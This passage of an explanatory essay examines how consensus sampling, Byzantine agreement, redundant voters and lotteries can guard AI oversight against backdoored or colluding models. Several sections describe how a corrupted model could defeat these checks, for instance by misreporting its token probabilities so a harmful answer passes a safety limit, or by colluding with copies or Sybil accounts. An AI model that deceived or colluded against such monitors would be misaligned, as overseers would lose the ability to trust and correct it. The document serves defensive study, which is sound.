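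Token-by-token rules also weaken the mathematical guarantee, because every token adds its own allowance. In a language experiment by Vyas and colleagues, the allowance averaged 0.228 bits per token for the larger pair of models, which comes to about 23 bits over 100 tokens, or a factor of roughly seven million. They point out that the chance of reproducing a particular text by accident shrinks even faster as the text gets longer, so the limit can still protect against copying. That argument does not apply to a security flaw that takes up a few tokens of a long program, because the allowance grows with the program but the flaw does not become less likely.

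*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that still works with whole answers but never abstains. After R failed tries, it releases one of the rejected answers. The paper compares the two methods in simulations with probabilities based on small Qwen models, using artificially distorted versions to stand in for corrupted models.

| Method and setting | Answer drawn from a safe model | Answer drawn from a corrupted model | No answer |
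|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, corrupted minority | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% |
| Version without abstention, corrupted minority | 82.88% | 17.12% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, colluding models | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% |
| Version without abstention, colluding models | 67.90% | 32.10% | 0% |

Removing abstention greatly increases the number of answers from safe models, but it also more than doubles the number from corrupted ones. These figures show only where an answer came from, not which method releases less harm. Consensus sampling may release a corrupted model's answer because the safe models were nearly as likely to write it, and such an answer can be harmless.

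The proof for the new method is also weakest where abstention is the biggest problem. It adds a term for cases where all R tries fail and treats that term as negligible. If each try has a 1% chance of release and R is 10, all the tries fail 90% of the time, so the fallback chooses most of the answers. The fallback shortlists the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance, then picks the one whose k − s highest probabilities have the largest sum. Corrupted models can raise that sum by reporting high probabilities for the answer they want.

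### The need for models that agree but fail differently

Consensus sampling offers no protection if every model would give the harmful answer. To exploit a backdoor, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. But Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks work on many models at once, regardless of how each was trained, and the program would treat the resulting agreement as a sign of safety. It also counts copies of one model separately, so one supplier using several names could provide all the agreement an answer needs.

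Operators therefore face a tradeoff between avoiding shared flaws and getting enough overlap. Models from different developers are less likely to share a flaw, but they overlap less, so the program abstains more. Using models trained on the same data increases overlap, but any flaw they learned from that data passes as consensus. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small model, which is unlikely to hide messages because its abilities are limited, write the final answer using short hints from different large models. The results should overlap more because the same small model writes all of them, but every candidate answer would then share that model's flaws.

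They also describe a version that multiplies the acceptance probability by 2^L, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer, but it multiplies the limit on risk by the same factor and allows L more bits of leakage. They argue that a large L may be acceptable in practice, because an attacker who does not know what the safe models would write may be unable to use all of that allowance.

### Who has to report honestly

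The proof assumes that each model draws its answers from the probabilities it reports. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model able to misreport them could cause risks outside their analysis. A short calculation, not in their paper, shows how large those risks can be. Suppose there are three models, s is 2 and R is 10, and the two safe models each give a harmful answer a probability of one in a million. The third model always produces that answer. If it reports its true probability of 1, the program releases the answer about once in a million tries, and the chance of release over ten tries is at most one in 100,000.

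Suppose the third model still always produces the harmful answer but reports a probability of one in a million. All three reported probabilities are then equal, so the average of the two lowest equals the average of all three, and the program accepts the answer every time it draws it. It draws from the third model on a third of tries, so the harmful answer comes out at least 33% of the time, more than 33,000 times the supposed limit. If the program rejects everything the safe models write, the harmful answer comes out within ten tries 98% of the time. One model that misreports its probabilities can break the limit even when the operator is right that the other two are safe.

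Kalai and colleagues note that a program can easily check whether the reported probabilities for the next token add up to one. That check would not catch the lie, because the third model could report an honest model's probabilities, which add up to one, while drawing its answers from somewhere else. A low reported probability is not suspicious either, since almost any particular long answer has a tiny probability. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* requires, for an added feedback step, that models cannot later alter or deny the probabilities they reported, and suggests a blockchain to enforce this, but such a record would preserve false reports as well as true ones.

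A better safeguard is for the operator's program to draw every token itself from the probabilities a model reports, and to use the same probabilities in the acceptance test. A model could then no longer report one set of probabilities and sample its answers from another. The program would need full probabilities for every token, which commercial services may not provide. When Narang and colleagues tested token-by-token rules on GPT-3.5 and Kimi K2.6 through such services, they received only shortened lists of likely tokens. The rule that takes the lowest probability often abstained because the two lists had no token in common.

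If the operator has every model's weights and runs all the models, users have to trust the operator and its machines. If each developer runs its own model and sends back finished answers with their probabilities, users have to trust every developer, because any one of them could carry out the attack in the calculation. In both cases, running the sampler is a decisive step. Whoever controls its random numbers can make it accept the answer with probabilities of 0.5, 0.001 and 0.001 every time. Whoever sets s and R decides how much agreement an answer needs and how many chances it gets.

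## Agents that must agree without a central judge

Whoever runs the sampler in consensus sampling can decide what it releases. Agents could do without an operator by exchanging messages until they agree on an answer. Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement. The honest agents must all reach the same decision, and a few faulty or malicious agents must not be able to make them adopt a bad one.

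### The one-third limit

The name dates from 1982, when Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all attack or all retreat, although some of the others are traitors. N generals can cope with B traitors only if

N ≥ 3B + 1.

A group of four can therefore tolerate one Byzantine member, and a group of seven can tolerate two. An honest majority is not enough, because a group of three cannot tolerate one Byzantine member even when the other two are honest.

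Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. The first lieutenant received "attack", but the second says the order was "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent them different orders. The first lieutenant can't tell which, so he has to act the same way in both cases. He must obey the order if the commander is loyal, so he attacks. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who did receive "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants by sending each a different order.

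Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. The lieutenants again tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants end up with the same three reports, so they make the same decision. Larger groups have to repeat the exchange for every report. With seven generals and up to two traitors, passing on a single order takes 156 messages.

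Three generals cannot cope with one traitor, and the limit for larger groups follows from this. If nine generals could cope with three traitors, then three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of three.

Unforgeable signatures remove the limit. A lying lieutenant can no longer invent an order from the commander, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who has signed two different orders. Lamport and colleagues prove that the loyal generals can then reach the same decision however many traitors there are. That decision can still be a bad one, because if the generals decide by majority vote, enough traitors can outvote the rest.

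### No agreement and wrong agreement

A group can fail by never settling on an answer or by settling on a wrong one. In code review, the first failure leaves a change waiting and the second leads to a harmful change being merged. Berdoz and colleagues found that Byzantine agents mostly caused the first kind of failure, and they also tested groups with only honest agents.

Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, it announced a number with a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without agreement. An agreement was valid if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

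Of 600 runs without a Byzantine agent, only 41.6% reached a valid agreement. The figure was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. The model mattered more than group size. Agents running on Qwen3-14B succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. No agent had reason to prefer one number to another, and all saw the same announcements, so a one-line program that adopted the lowest number from the first round would have succeeded every time.

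Warning agents that Byzantine agents might be present also hurt performance when there were none. With the warning, Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long. The instructions may have contributed, because they told agents both that everyone had to propose the same number and that it was fine if Byzantine agents never agreed. An agent that took the first instruction literally would never vote to stop while any other agent proposed a different number.

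The stopping rule gives Byzantine agents another way to block a decision. With eight honest agents and four Byzantine ones, stopping takes eight of the twelve votes. If the Byzantine agents always vote to continue, a single hesitant honest agent can keep the run going. With five Byzantine agents, stopping takes nine of thirteen votes, so the eight honest agents cannot stop the run on their own. Lowering the threshold has the same trade-off as it does for merges. If half the votes were enough, blocking would be harder, but four Byzantine agents out of twelve could end a run too early with only two honest votes.

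Byzantine agents in the simulation could not tell different agents different things, which is the behaviour that gives rise to the one-third limit. The groups therefore failed against a weaker opponent than the classical theory assumes.

### Discarding the extremes

A program can protect the agents by filtering what they read. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) put a filter from classical work on Byzantine agreement in front of each honest agent's model. The filter removes the B lowest and B highest announced numbers before the model sees them.

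Suppose five agents announce 10, 20, 21, 22 and 50, and one of them may be Byzantine. The filter removes 10 and 50, leaving 20, 21 and 22. If the Byzantine agent announced 50, the filter has also removed an honest 10, but the remaining numbers are within the honest range. If that agent announces 0 instead, the filter removes 0 and 22, leaving 10, 20 and 21. Whatever number it announces, the average of the remaining numbers stays between 17 and 21. Without the filter, the average of all five would be 14.6 if it announced 0 and 24.6 if it announced 50.

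The one-third limit applies to the filter too. Suppose two honest agents hold 20 and 30, and a Byzantine agent tells the first one 10 and the second one 40. The first sees 10, 20 and 30, and the filter leaves it with 20. The second sees 20, 30 and 40 and is left with 30, so neither moves. If a third honest agent holds 20, the agent at 30 sees 20, 20, 30 and 40, is left with 20 and 30, and can move to 25.

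In the main experiment, 15 honest agents had to agree on a number from 0 to 50, with a growing number of Byzantine agents among them. Under the classical formula, 15 honest agents can tolerate up to seven Byzantine ones. Groups without the filter often failed well below that limit, while groups with it agreed in nearly every run, even above the limit. In a smaller test at the same setting, unfiltered groups agreed in one of ten runs with two Byzantine agents and three of ten with four, while filtered groups agreed in all twenty runs.

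An operator rarely knows B exactly, so Anand and Pappas also set the filter to remove six numbers from each end when only zero, two or four agents were Byzantine. The filtered groups agreed every time, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of the time without the filter. The filter helped even when every agent was honest, probably because the remaining numbers were close together.

They did not test a filter that removes too few numbers. If three honest agents announce 20, 21 and 22, two Byzantine agents both announce 50, and the filter removes only one number from each end, the honest agents are left with 21, 22 and 50.

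These results are encouraging but come from easy conditions. The agents ran on a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters, and each figure comes from 10 to 30 runs. With two Byzantine agents and no filter, groups agreed in 40% of runs when they had 10 rounds, 70% with 20 and 20% with 30, which suggests how noisy the figures are. The Byzantine agents did not know about the filter and had instructions to push towards the top or bottom of the scale, where the filter removes numbers first. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an agent proposing numbers inside the honest range could get past it.

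The experiment also counted agreement among all the honest agents as a success even if none of them had started with the agreed number, so its success rates are not comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues. The classical proof assumes that each member calculates its next number from the filtered list by a fixed formula, but a language model given the same list can output any number.

### Answers that a program cannot sort

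A program can find the extremes in a list of numbers but not in a list of explanations. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, have each agent score the others' answers and discard those with the lowest scores. They call the method Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent does the following:

1. It answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
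2. It sends its answer to its neighbours, the agents it can exchange messages with.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer, after trying to solve the problem itself.
4. It looks at the answers that scored below its own and discards up to F of them, starting with the lowest. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that the operator expects any agent to have.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then revises its own answer or keeps it.

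The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose F is 3, an agent's own answer is 0.7, and its neighbours' answers are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Four of these are below 0.7, and the agent discards the lowest three. If its own answer were 0.15, it would discard only 0.1.

Lee and colleagues also require that, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside it. Some agent's answer can then still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, after every agent has discarded F neighbours. Without this condition, agents could settle on different answers. Suppose two teams of five agents each talk freely among themselves, but each agent has only one neighbour in the other team. If F is 1, every agent might discard that neighbour, leaving the teams with no contact.

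Seven agents who all talk to each other meet this condition with F = 3, although the classical formula allows only two Byzantine members out of seven. The two results are compatible because Self-Anchored Consensus offers weaker guarantees. Information keeps flowing, and an answer that survives an agent's filter scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent, but the honest agents are not guaranteed to agree. The agent applying the filter also assigns the scores, so the guarantee about scores means little if a wrong answer convinces that agent.

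Lee and colleagues compared the method with CP-WBFT, which relies on each agent's self-reported confidence. Each group had seven agents. In the first three tests below, four ran on a stronger model, two ran on a weaker one, and one was Byzantine. In the last test, four ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and three were Byzantine. The Byzantine agents always claimed full confidence. The figures show how often the strong agents were right, with ranges where results differed between network layouts.

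| Mathematics problems | Before any exchange | After CP-WBFT | After Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | 77–81% | 41–50% | 77–80% |
| MATH-500 | 68–69% | 47–55% | 71–72% |
| AIME 2025 | 74–78% | 0–18% | 67–70% |
| HMMT-25 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

Trusting self-reported confidence did severe damage, most of which Self-Anchored Consensus prevented. But the strong agents gained from the exchange in every layout only on MATH-500. They gained in one layout out of three on the 100 MATH problems and lost accuracy on the two harder sets. On HMMT-25, all four strong agents were right on every problem before the exchange, so a plain majority vote on the seven opening answers would have been right on every problem. After six rounds of discussion, the majority was right on 93.3%. Stan and Napoletano's council also did better under attack when the aggregator counted only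 the opening proposals. The weaker agents did benefit from the exchange, and their accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 43% to between 55% and 60%.

The attack was also easy to recognise, because the Byzantine agents sent a weak model's answers to unrelated questions. An agent that could solve the problem had little difficulty rejecting them. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested both the trimming filter and Self-Anchored Consensus against a member trained to mislead the group, and found that these defences helped only partly or not at all.

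The agents produce the scores themselves, so the method fails when they judge badly. Lee and colleagues describe an overconfident agent that gives correct neighbours low scores, discards them and stays wrong. The score parser is another weak point because it takes the first number in the model's reply and clips it to between 0 and 1. A model that ignored the requested format and began its reply with "Step 1" would give the answer a perfect score.

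The scoring also takes many more model calls. Seven agents need 91 calls for six rounds, compared with seven for a vote on their first answers.

### Replacing the leader

In many agreement protocols, a leader proposes an answer and the other members vote on it. If too few approve, the group starts again, often with a new leader. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, identify two weaknesses. Several Byzantine leaders in a row can delay the decision for a long time, which is expensive when each attempt requires new model calls. The group may also approve a mediocre proposal even though another member has a better answer that never comes to a vote.

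Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents answer the question independently, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The evaluators send their scores to each other and combine them with the geometric median, which RoPoLL also uses. Honest evaluators run the same calculation on the same scores, so they all select the same answer. The user accepts the answer that most evaluators report.

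This only works if every evaluator has the same scores, so the agents sign their messages and use a broadcast protocol that prevents a Byzantine agent from sending different scores to different evaluators. As with the generals, signatures allow the system to work even when more than a third of its members are Byzantine, but a majority of the evaluators must still be honest.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 exam questions correctly. Jo and Park did not run the two leader-based alternatives, whose scores of 64 and 50 assume that the leader's answer ranked about a third of the way down the workers' answers in one case and halfway down in the other. The gap therefore depends largely on the assumed rank of the leader's answer. The evaluators, which included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were also much stronger than the workers, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. The comparison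 doesn't show how well a single evaluator would have done answering the questions itself.

The delay figures also come from the worst case for leader-based protocols. In a simulation, DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of the number of Byzantine agents. The leader-based protocols took steadily longer as that number grew, because the simulation put all the Byzantine leaders first.

Jo and Park tested how many Byzantine evaluators DecentLLMs could tolerate on one question. They started with eight honest evaluators and added Byzantine ones, which gave full marks to a Byzantine worker and zero to every other worker. DecentLLMs chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators. With seven, it chose the Byzantine worker's answer, even though eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest.

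An honest majority was therefore not quite enough. The geometric median stays within a certain distance of the honest scores, but that distance can be large enough to change which answer ranks first, particularly when honest evaluators disagree. In this case, their total scores for the best answer ranged from 66 to 100 points. The ordinary median of the totals would still have ranked the best answer above the Byzantine worker's. The best answer's median is 66 with seven zeros added, while the Byzantine worker's is 39 with seven scores of 100 added.

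### What the members still have in common

These groups have no judge, but the members of each group depend on the same components. Every honest agent in the experiment by Anand and Pappas used the same filter with the same value of B. Anyone who could change the filter's code could decide what all 15 agents read, without corrupting any of them. In Self-Anchored Consensus, the members share F, the scoring prompt and the parser, so a flaw in any of these affects them all.

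The members also share a rule for when to stop. In the groups that Berdoz and colleagues studied, a central program delivered the messages, counted the votes and declared the result. The agents chose the number, but the program could have ended a run while they disagreed. Self-Anchored Consensus stops after a fixed number of rounds and leaves the operator with seven answers. If the operator needs a single answer, someone has to take a final vote, and whoever counts it can change the result. In DecentLLMs, the software that compares the evaluators' replies for the user can also change the result.

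The one-third limit applies to how many members fail, and members that run on the same model are not separate in this sense, because one bad update to the model can make them all fail together. In the first two studies, all the agents in each group ran on the same model. Jo and Park used more variety, but three of the eight honest evaluators were OpenAI models, so a fault common to that company's models could have affected all three at once.

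### One party with many members

An attacker who can't corrupt any existing member may be able to add new ones. Nine honest members can tolerate at most four Byzantine ones, so a single party can exceed the limit by registering five accounts. Douceur named this tactic in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that a large system cannot prevent it without a central authority that vouches for each member's identity.

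The alternatives all have gaps. A group can make each account prove it has its own computer, for instance by solving a puzzle that takes a known amount of calculation, but an attacker with ten times the minimum computing power can still pass as ten members. The group also has to test all the accounts at once, or one computer can solve the puzzles one after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because if three vouchers are enough, an attacker with three accounts can admit as many more as it likes.

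A central authority solves the problem but brings back a single decisive step. Whoever runs the register of members can admit enough Byzantine ones, or exclude enough honest ones, to exceed any limit the system tolerates. How serious this is depends on where the agents operate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where no central authority exists. A company that runs all its own code reviewers already controls who they are, so an agreement protocol protects it against a corrupted reviewer but not against a corrupted administrator. On the open internet, nobody can say with authority how many of the members are separate parties.

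In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, which examined the site's exposed database, reports only 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, and people could post while posing as agents. A rule of one agent per owner would not have been enough to protect a vote there, because a Wiz researcher also obtained credentials that would have let him impersonate any agent on the site (Fortune, 2026).

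## Older designs without a single voter: triplicated circuits and the election of the Doge

The component that counts the members' votes can fail as easily as the members can. Computer engineers faced this problem in the 1950s, when machines ran on thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes, and they responded by copying the vote-counting component. The nobles of Venice had faced a similar problem in the 13th century. To keep any one family from controlling the election of their head of state, the Doge, they drew lots to decide who would vote.

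### Three modules and one voter

In triple modular redundancy, three identical modules do the same calculation, and a circuit called a voter passes on the output that at least two of them give. The voter is the aggregator and the modules are the members. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed this design for computers that nobody could repair during use, such as those in spacecraft. If each module works with probability r, independently of the others, and the voter works with probability v, the system works with probability

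v(3r² − 2r³).

The part in brackets is Condorcet's formula for three jurors. When r is 0.95 and the voter is perfect, the system works 99.3% of the time. If the voter also works only 95% of the time, the system works 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than a single module with no voter. The voter has to work at least 95.7% of the time for the system to be more reliable than a single module.

Electronic Design's *Redundancy Promises High Reliability* reports that the Courier communications satellite had two redundant systems but still failed, because the mechanism that selected between them broke.

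### Three voters

A long calculation passes through many stages, so the engineers could put three voters between stages, one in front of each module. Every voter reads all three of the previous stage's outputs. If one voter fails, it spoils the input of only one module, and the other two modules outvote that one at the next stage. A voter and the module it feeds both work with probability vr, so the stage works with probability 3(vr)² − 2(vr)³. With v and r both at 0.95, that is 97.3%.

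The difference grows with the number of stages. A chain of ten single modules works 60% of the time. If each of the ten stages has three modules and one voter, the chain works 56% of the time. With three voters per stage, it works 76% of the time.

Lyons and Vanderkulk consider a computer with a 37% chance of finishing its task without a failure. By their formula, running three whole copies and taking a majority at the end would lower the chance to 31%, because each copy is more likely to fail than not. Dividing the computer into 67 modules, triplicating each one and putting three voters in front of every trio raises the chance to 95%, if each voter is 99.9% reliable. This makes the machine 3.2 times its original size. The best result, 98.8%, takes 1,000 modules and about six times the original equipment. Dividing the computer further lowers the chance again, because the machine then consists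 mostly of voters.

These figures apply to parts that fail at random. An attacker can choose which modules to corrupt, and corrupting two in the same trio is enough to decide the result. In the machine with 67 trios, which has 201 modules, two modules that fail at random belong to the same trio only 1% of the time.

### The last output

Copying the voters removes the single voter from every stage except the last. The three final modules produce three outputs, and if the machine needs a single output, something must combine them. Von Neumann had pointed out in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) that a machine with a single output cannot be more reliable than the component that produces it. In the ten-stage example, a final voter that works 95% of the time lowers the chance of a correct result from 76% to 73%.

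Von Neumann's lectures, which he published in 1956, also show how good the voters need to be. He considered components that err now and then but do not break for good. If every voter errs with probability ε and the signal passes through one triplicated stage after another, the error on each line settles at

½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

For voters that err 5% of the time, this is 5.9%, however many stages there are. If the voters err at least one time in six, errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss. Passing answers through many layers of model aggregators would have the same effect if each aggregator erred that often.

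Von Neumann avoided depending on a single final component by sending each signal along a bundle of wires. At least 93% of the wires have to be on for a "yes" and at most 7% for a "no", and anything in between counts as a malfunction. With components that err 0.5% of the time, the chance of a malfunction in one operation is about 3% with 1,000 wires and about 3 in 10 billion with 10,000. Something still has to read the bundle and judge how many wires are on, and his calculation does not include errors made at that step.

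In the merge example, three separate programs could each count the reviewers' approvals, and the server that holds the code could merge a change only when at least two of the programs sign it. An attacker would then have to corrupt either two counting programs or the server alone, but a server that only compares signatures is much easier to check than a program that reads reports. Users could instead do the comparison themselves by downloading the code from three servers and installing it only if two copies match. A faulty comparison would then harm only one user.

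### Copies that fail together

The formulas assume that modules fail independently, which is reasonable for worn-out parts but not for a mistake in the design, since all three copies contain it. Suppose each module still fails 5% of the time, but 1% of the time all three fail together from a common cause. With a perfect voter, the system then fails 1.5% of the time instead of 0.7%. About two thirds of these failures come from the common cause, so better voters can't prevent them.

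Von Neumann ran into the same difficulty inside his bundles. When one component's output splits into three wires, all three carry the same error, so a majority of them corrects nothing. He shuffled the wires between stages so that each voter would read from different components. Shuffling works because the components' own errors are independent. It can't help when language models share a blind spot, so triplicating them protects only against a crashed server or an unlucky sample. Likewise, a single exploit can compromise all three voters if they run the same code.

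### Choosing the panel by lot

A lottery addresses a different weakness, which is that an attacker can find out in advance whom to corrupt. If a fixed panel of five decides by majority, three known seats are enough. Now suppose the operator has 30 possible reviewers and draws a new panel of five for each change. Even if six of the 30 collude, the chance that they get at least three seats is

[C(6,3)·C(24,2) + C(6,4)·C(24,1) + C(6,5)] / C(30,5) = 5,886 / 142,506,

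or 4.1%. With three colluders it is 0.25%. If the panel has nine seats and six of the 30 collude, they win a majority 0.46% of the time.

The protection applies to one decision at a time. Over 100 changes, six colluders would have a 98.5% chance of controlling at least one panel of five. That may be acceptable if each bad change does limited damage, but not if a single one can install a backdoor. An agent that is allowed to resubmit a refused change gets a new draw each time, so the operator should send resubmitted changes back to the same panel.

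The lottery also helps only if the attacker has to act before the draw. Someone who can corrupt reviewers after learning who they are again needs to corrupt only three. Molinari (2020) notes in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* that the Venetians sequestered their voters to deter vote rigging. Isolating reviewers does not help if the attack is in the material under review, because text in a code change that misleads every copy of a model will mislead whichever copies the lottery selects.

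### Ten rounds in Venice

From 1268 until the Republic fell in 1797, Venice elected its Doge by alternating lotteries with votes. Wolf and colleagues borrowed the idea for their dropout defences from this procedure. The procedure began with the Great Council, the assembly of nobles, which had 480 eligible members in 1268.

| Step | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 electors | Lot, from the Great Council |
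| 2 | 9 electors | Lot, from the 30 |
| 3 | 40 electors | Vote of the 9, at least 7 approvals for each |
| 4 | 12 electors | Lot, from the 40 |
| 5 | 25 electors | Vote of the 12, at least 9 approvals for each |
| 6 | 9 electors | Lot, from the 25 |
| 7 | 45 electors | Vote of the 9, at least 7 approvals for each |
| 8 | 11 electors | Lot, from the 45 |
| 9 | 41 electors | Vote of the 11, at least 9 approvals for each |
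| 10 | The Doge | Vote of the 41, at least 25 approvals |

In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) analysed the procedure as a possible model for computers that have to choose a leader. They assumed two factions whose members never switch sides. A faction with at least 43 supporters was then certain to win if it held seven of the nine seats after step 2, because it could fill each later group with its own people. Its chance of winning was 80% with six seats, 61% with five, 39% with four, 20% with three and zero with two or fewer.

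These figures show how much an attacker gains by corrupting a given share of a large council while everyone else backs one rival.

| Share corrupted | Chance if everyone votes | Chance if nine members drawn by lot decide by majority | Chance under the Venetian procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 40% | 0% | 27% | 33% |
| 60% | 100% | 73% | 67% |
| 75% | 100% | 95% | 88% |

An attacker who controls less than half the council does better under the Venetian procedure than under a vote of all the members or a single draw. Mowbray and Gollmann found that each additional pair of rounds raised the minority's chances, though by less each time. They count the minority's better chances as an advantage, since they gave smaller factions a reason to accept the system. An operator who fears a corrupted minority would prefer the full vote or the single draw.

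The Venetian procedure is stronger than a majority vote only when most members are corrupt. Mowbray and Gollmann consider this realistic for computers, which are similar enough that one attack may succeed against most but not all of them. A majority vote would then always fail, but the Venetian procedure would sometimes produce an honest winner. With 60% of members corrupted, it does so about one time in three, which is useful for choosing a temporary leader but not for approving a dangerous action.

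The high approval thresholds also meant that whenever neither faction had seven of the nine seats, the two had to negotiate, and either could have stalled the election indefinitely. In a council of 480, a minority of 138 was more likely than not to reach this position at some point. No election stalled, but Mowbray and Gollmann doubt that software can negotiate as well as Venetian nobles, so they would fill the next group in proportion to each faction's seats. They also describe a version with seven rounds that gives almost the same results, and suggest that the extra complexity served mainly to show how seriously the nobles took the election.

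### Layers without a lottery

Several layers of voting are easier to capture than a single vote if the attacker can choose which seats to control. Suppose 27 members vote in nine groups of three. The nine majority results go into three groups of three, and a majority of the last three results makes the decision. An attacker needs two of the last three results, two of the three results behind each of them, and two of the three members behind each of those, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members are enough. A single majority vote of all 27 would take 14. With six layers and 729 members, 64 well-placed members are enough, fewer than 9% of the total.

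The eight must hold particular seats to gain control. Only 2,187 of the 2,220,075 ways to choose eight members out of 27 give control, so eight colluders in random seats succeed about once in 1,000 times. An operator who uses layers should therefore assign the seats by lot after the membership is fixed.

### Lots without a trusted drawer

The members could also produce the random numbers jointly, so that no one person has to draw the lots. The simplest version is collective coin flipping, in which n members together produce a 0 or a 1. If each announces a random bit and the result depends on whether the number of 1s is odd, one dishonest member who speaks last can choose the result. Taking the majority of the bits is safer, but the honest bits usually split almost evenly, so a coalition not much larger than √n can usually decide the result. With 27 members, five colluders who speak last get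 the result they want 86% of the time.

Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, showed that some voting rules are much more robust than a majority vote. Under one of them, the layered majority of three, a coalition has to grow roughly as n^0.63 before it gains much influence. The advantage is still small with 27 members, where five colluders in the best seats succeed 81% of the time. When the honest members agree, as competent reviewers of an obviously bad change should, a single large vote is harder to capture, because it takes 14 seats rather than the layered vote's eight. The layered vote is harder to capture in a large group whose honest members split evenly, as they might on a borderline case, and an attacker who can choose what to submit would choose borderline cases.

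*Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model* (Dodis, 2006) sets out the strict conditions on which the theorems depend. Everyone hears every message. The attacker chooses which members to corrupt before the protocol starts. The corrupted members coordinate, and in each round they speak after hearing the honest ones. The attacker also has unlimited computing power, so cryptography is useless. A scheme counts as resilient if the probability of each result stays above some fixed positive number however large the group becomes, so a resilient scheme can still be heavily biased.

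In a one-round scheme, each of n members announces one bit and a fixed rule produces the result. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* that no such rule can resist a constant share of corrupted members in large groups. If 0 and 1 are equally likely when everyone is honest, some coalition only slightly larger than n/log n can force a result with probability approaching one as n grows. Ajtai and Linial found a rule that only a coalition of order n/(log n)² or more can control. It is unknown whether a better rule exists, according to the lecture notes *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025).

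With many rounds, a group can resist any fixed share of corrupted members below one half. At one half or more, no scheme works, because a coalition that large can always force at least one of the two results. Most schemes first elect a leader, who then flips the coin. In Uriel Feige's method, every member picks a numbered bin at random, and those in the emptiest bin go on to the next round. This repeats until one member is left. Suppose 600 honest and 300 corrupted members choose among ten bins. The honest members spread out at about 60 per bin. The average bin holds 90 members, so the emptiest holds at most 90, and no more than about 30 of those are corrupted. If the corrupted members all crowd into one bin, that bin is not the emptiest, so they are eliminated.

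These guarantees weaken as the coalition approaches half of the members. If the attacker controls a share (1 − δ)/2 of the members, Feige's method elects an honest leader with probability at least a constant times δ^1.65. With 45% corrupted, δ is 0.1, so this lower bound is about 0.02 times the constant. For smaller coalitions, Alon and Naor (2002) proved in *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions* that there are many-round games in which a coalition with a share c of the members can influence the outcome with probability at most a constant times c. That constant is more than 3, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing once c reaches one third.

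The slides *Randomized Agreement Protocols* point out that electing a leader fails if the attacker can wait and corrupt whoever wins. Copies of one model have a similar problem, because an attacker who has found an input that misleads one copy can use it on the winner. The one-round limits matter less in AI oversight, because honest reviewers do not vote at random and an operator can use cryptography, for example by making members submit sealed bits before anyone reveals theirs. According to *Game Theoretically Fair Leader Election in O(log log n) Rounds*, standard cryptographic techniques allow an election that nobody can bias if most members are honest.

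### The person who draws and the list of names

Mowbray and Gollmann think the easiest way to attack the Venetian election was through the person who drew the lots. At first this was a nobleman appointed for the task. From 1328, the youngest member of the inner council prayed at St Mark's Basilica on election day and then took the first boy he saw to draw the lots. A faction could have trained a boy and sent him past the church at the right moment.

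A modern operator can combine random numbers from several sources. If each source commits to its number before seeing the others, the result is random as long as at least one source is honest. Without this safeguard, a rigged draw is hard to detect. Six colluders among 30 would hold a majority on 4.1% of panels by chance, so one such panel doesn't prove rigging, and an attacker who rigs only the draws that matter barely changes the totals.

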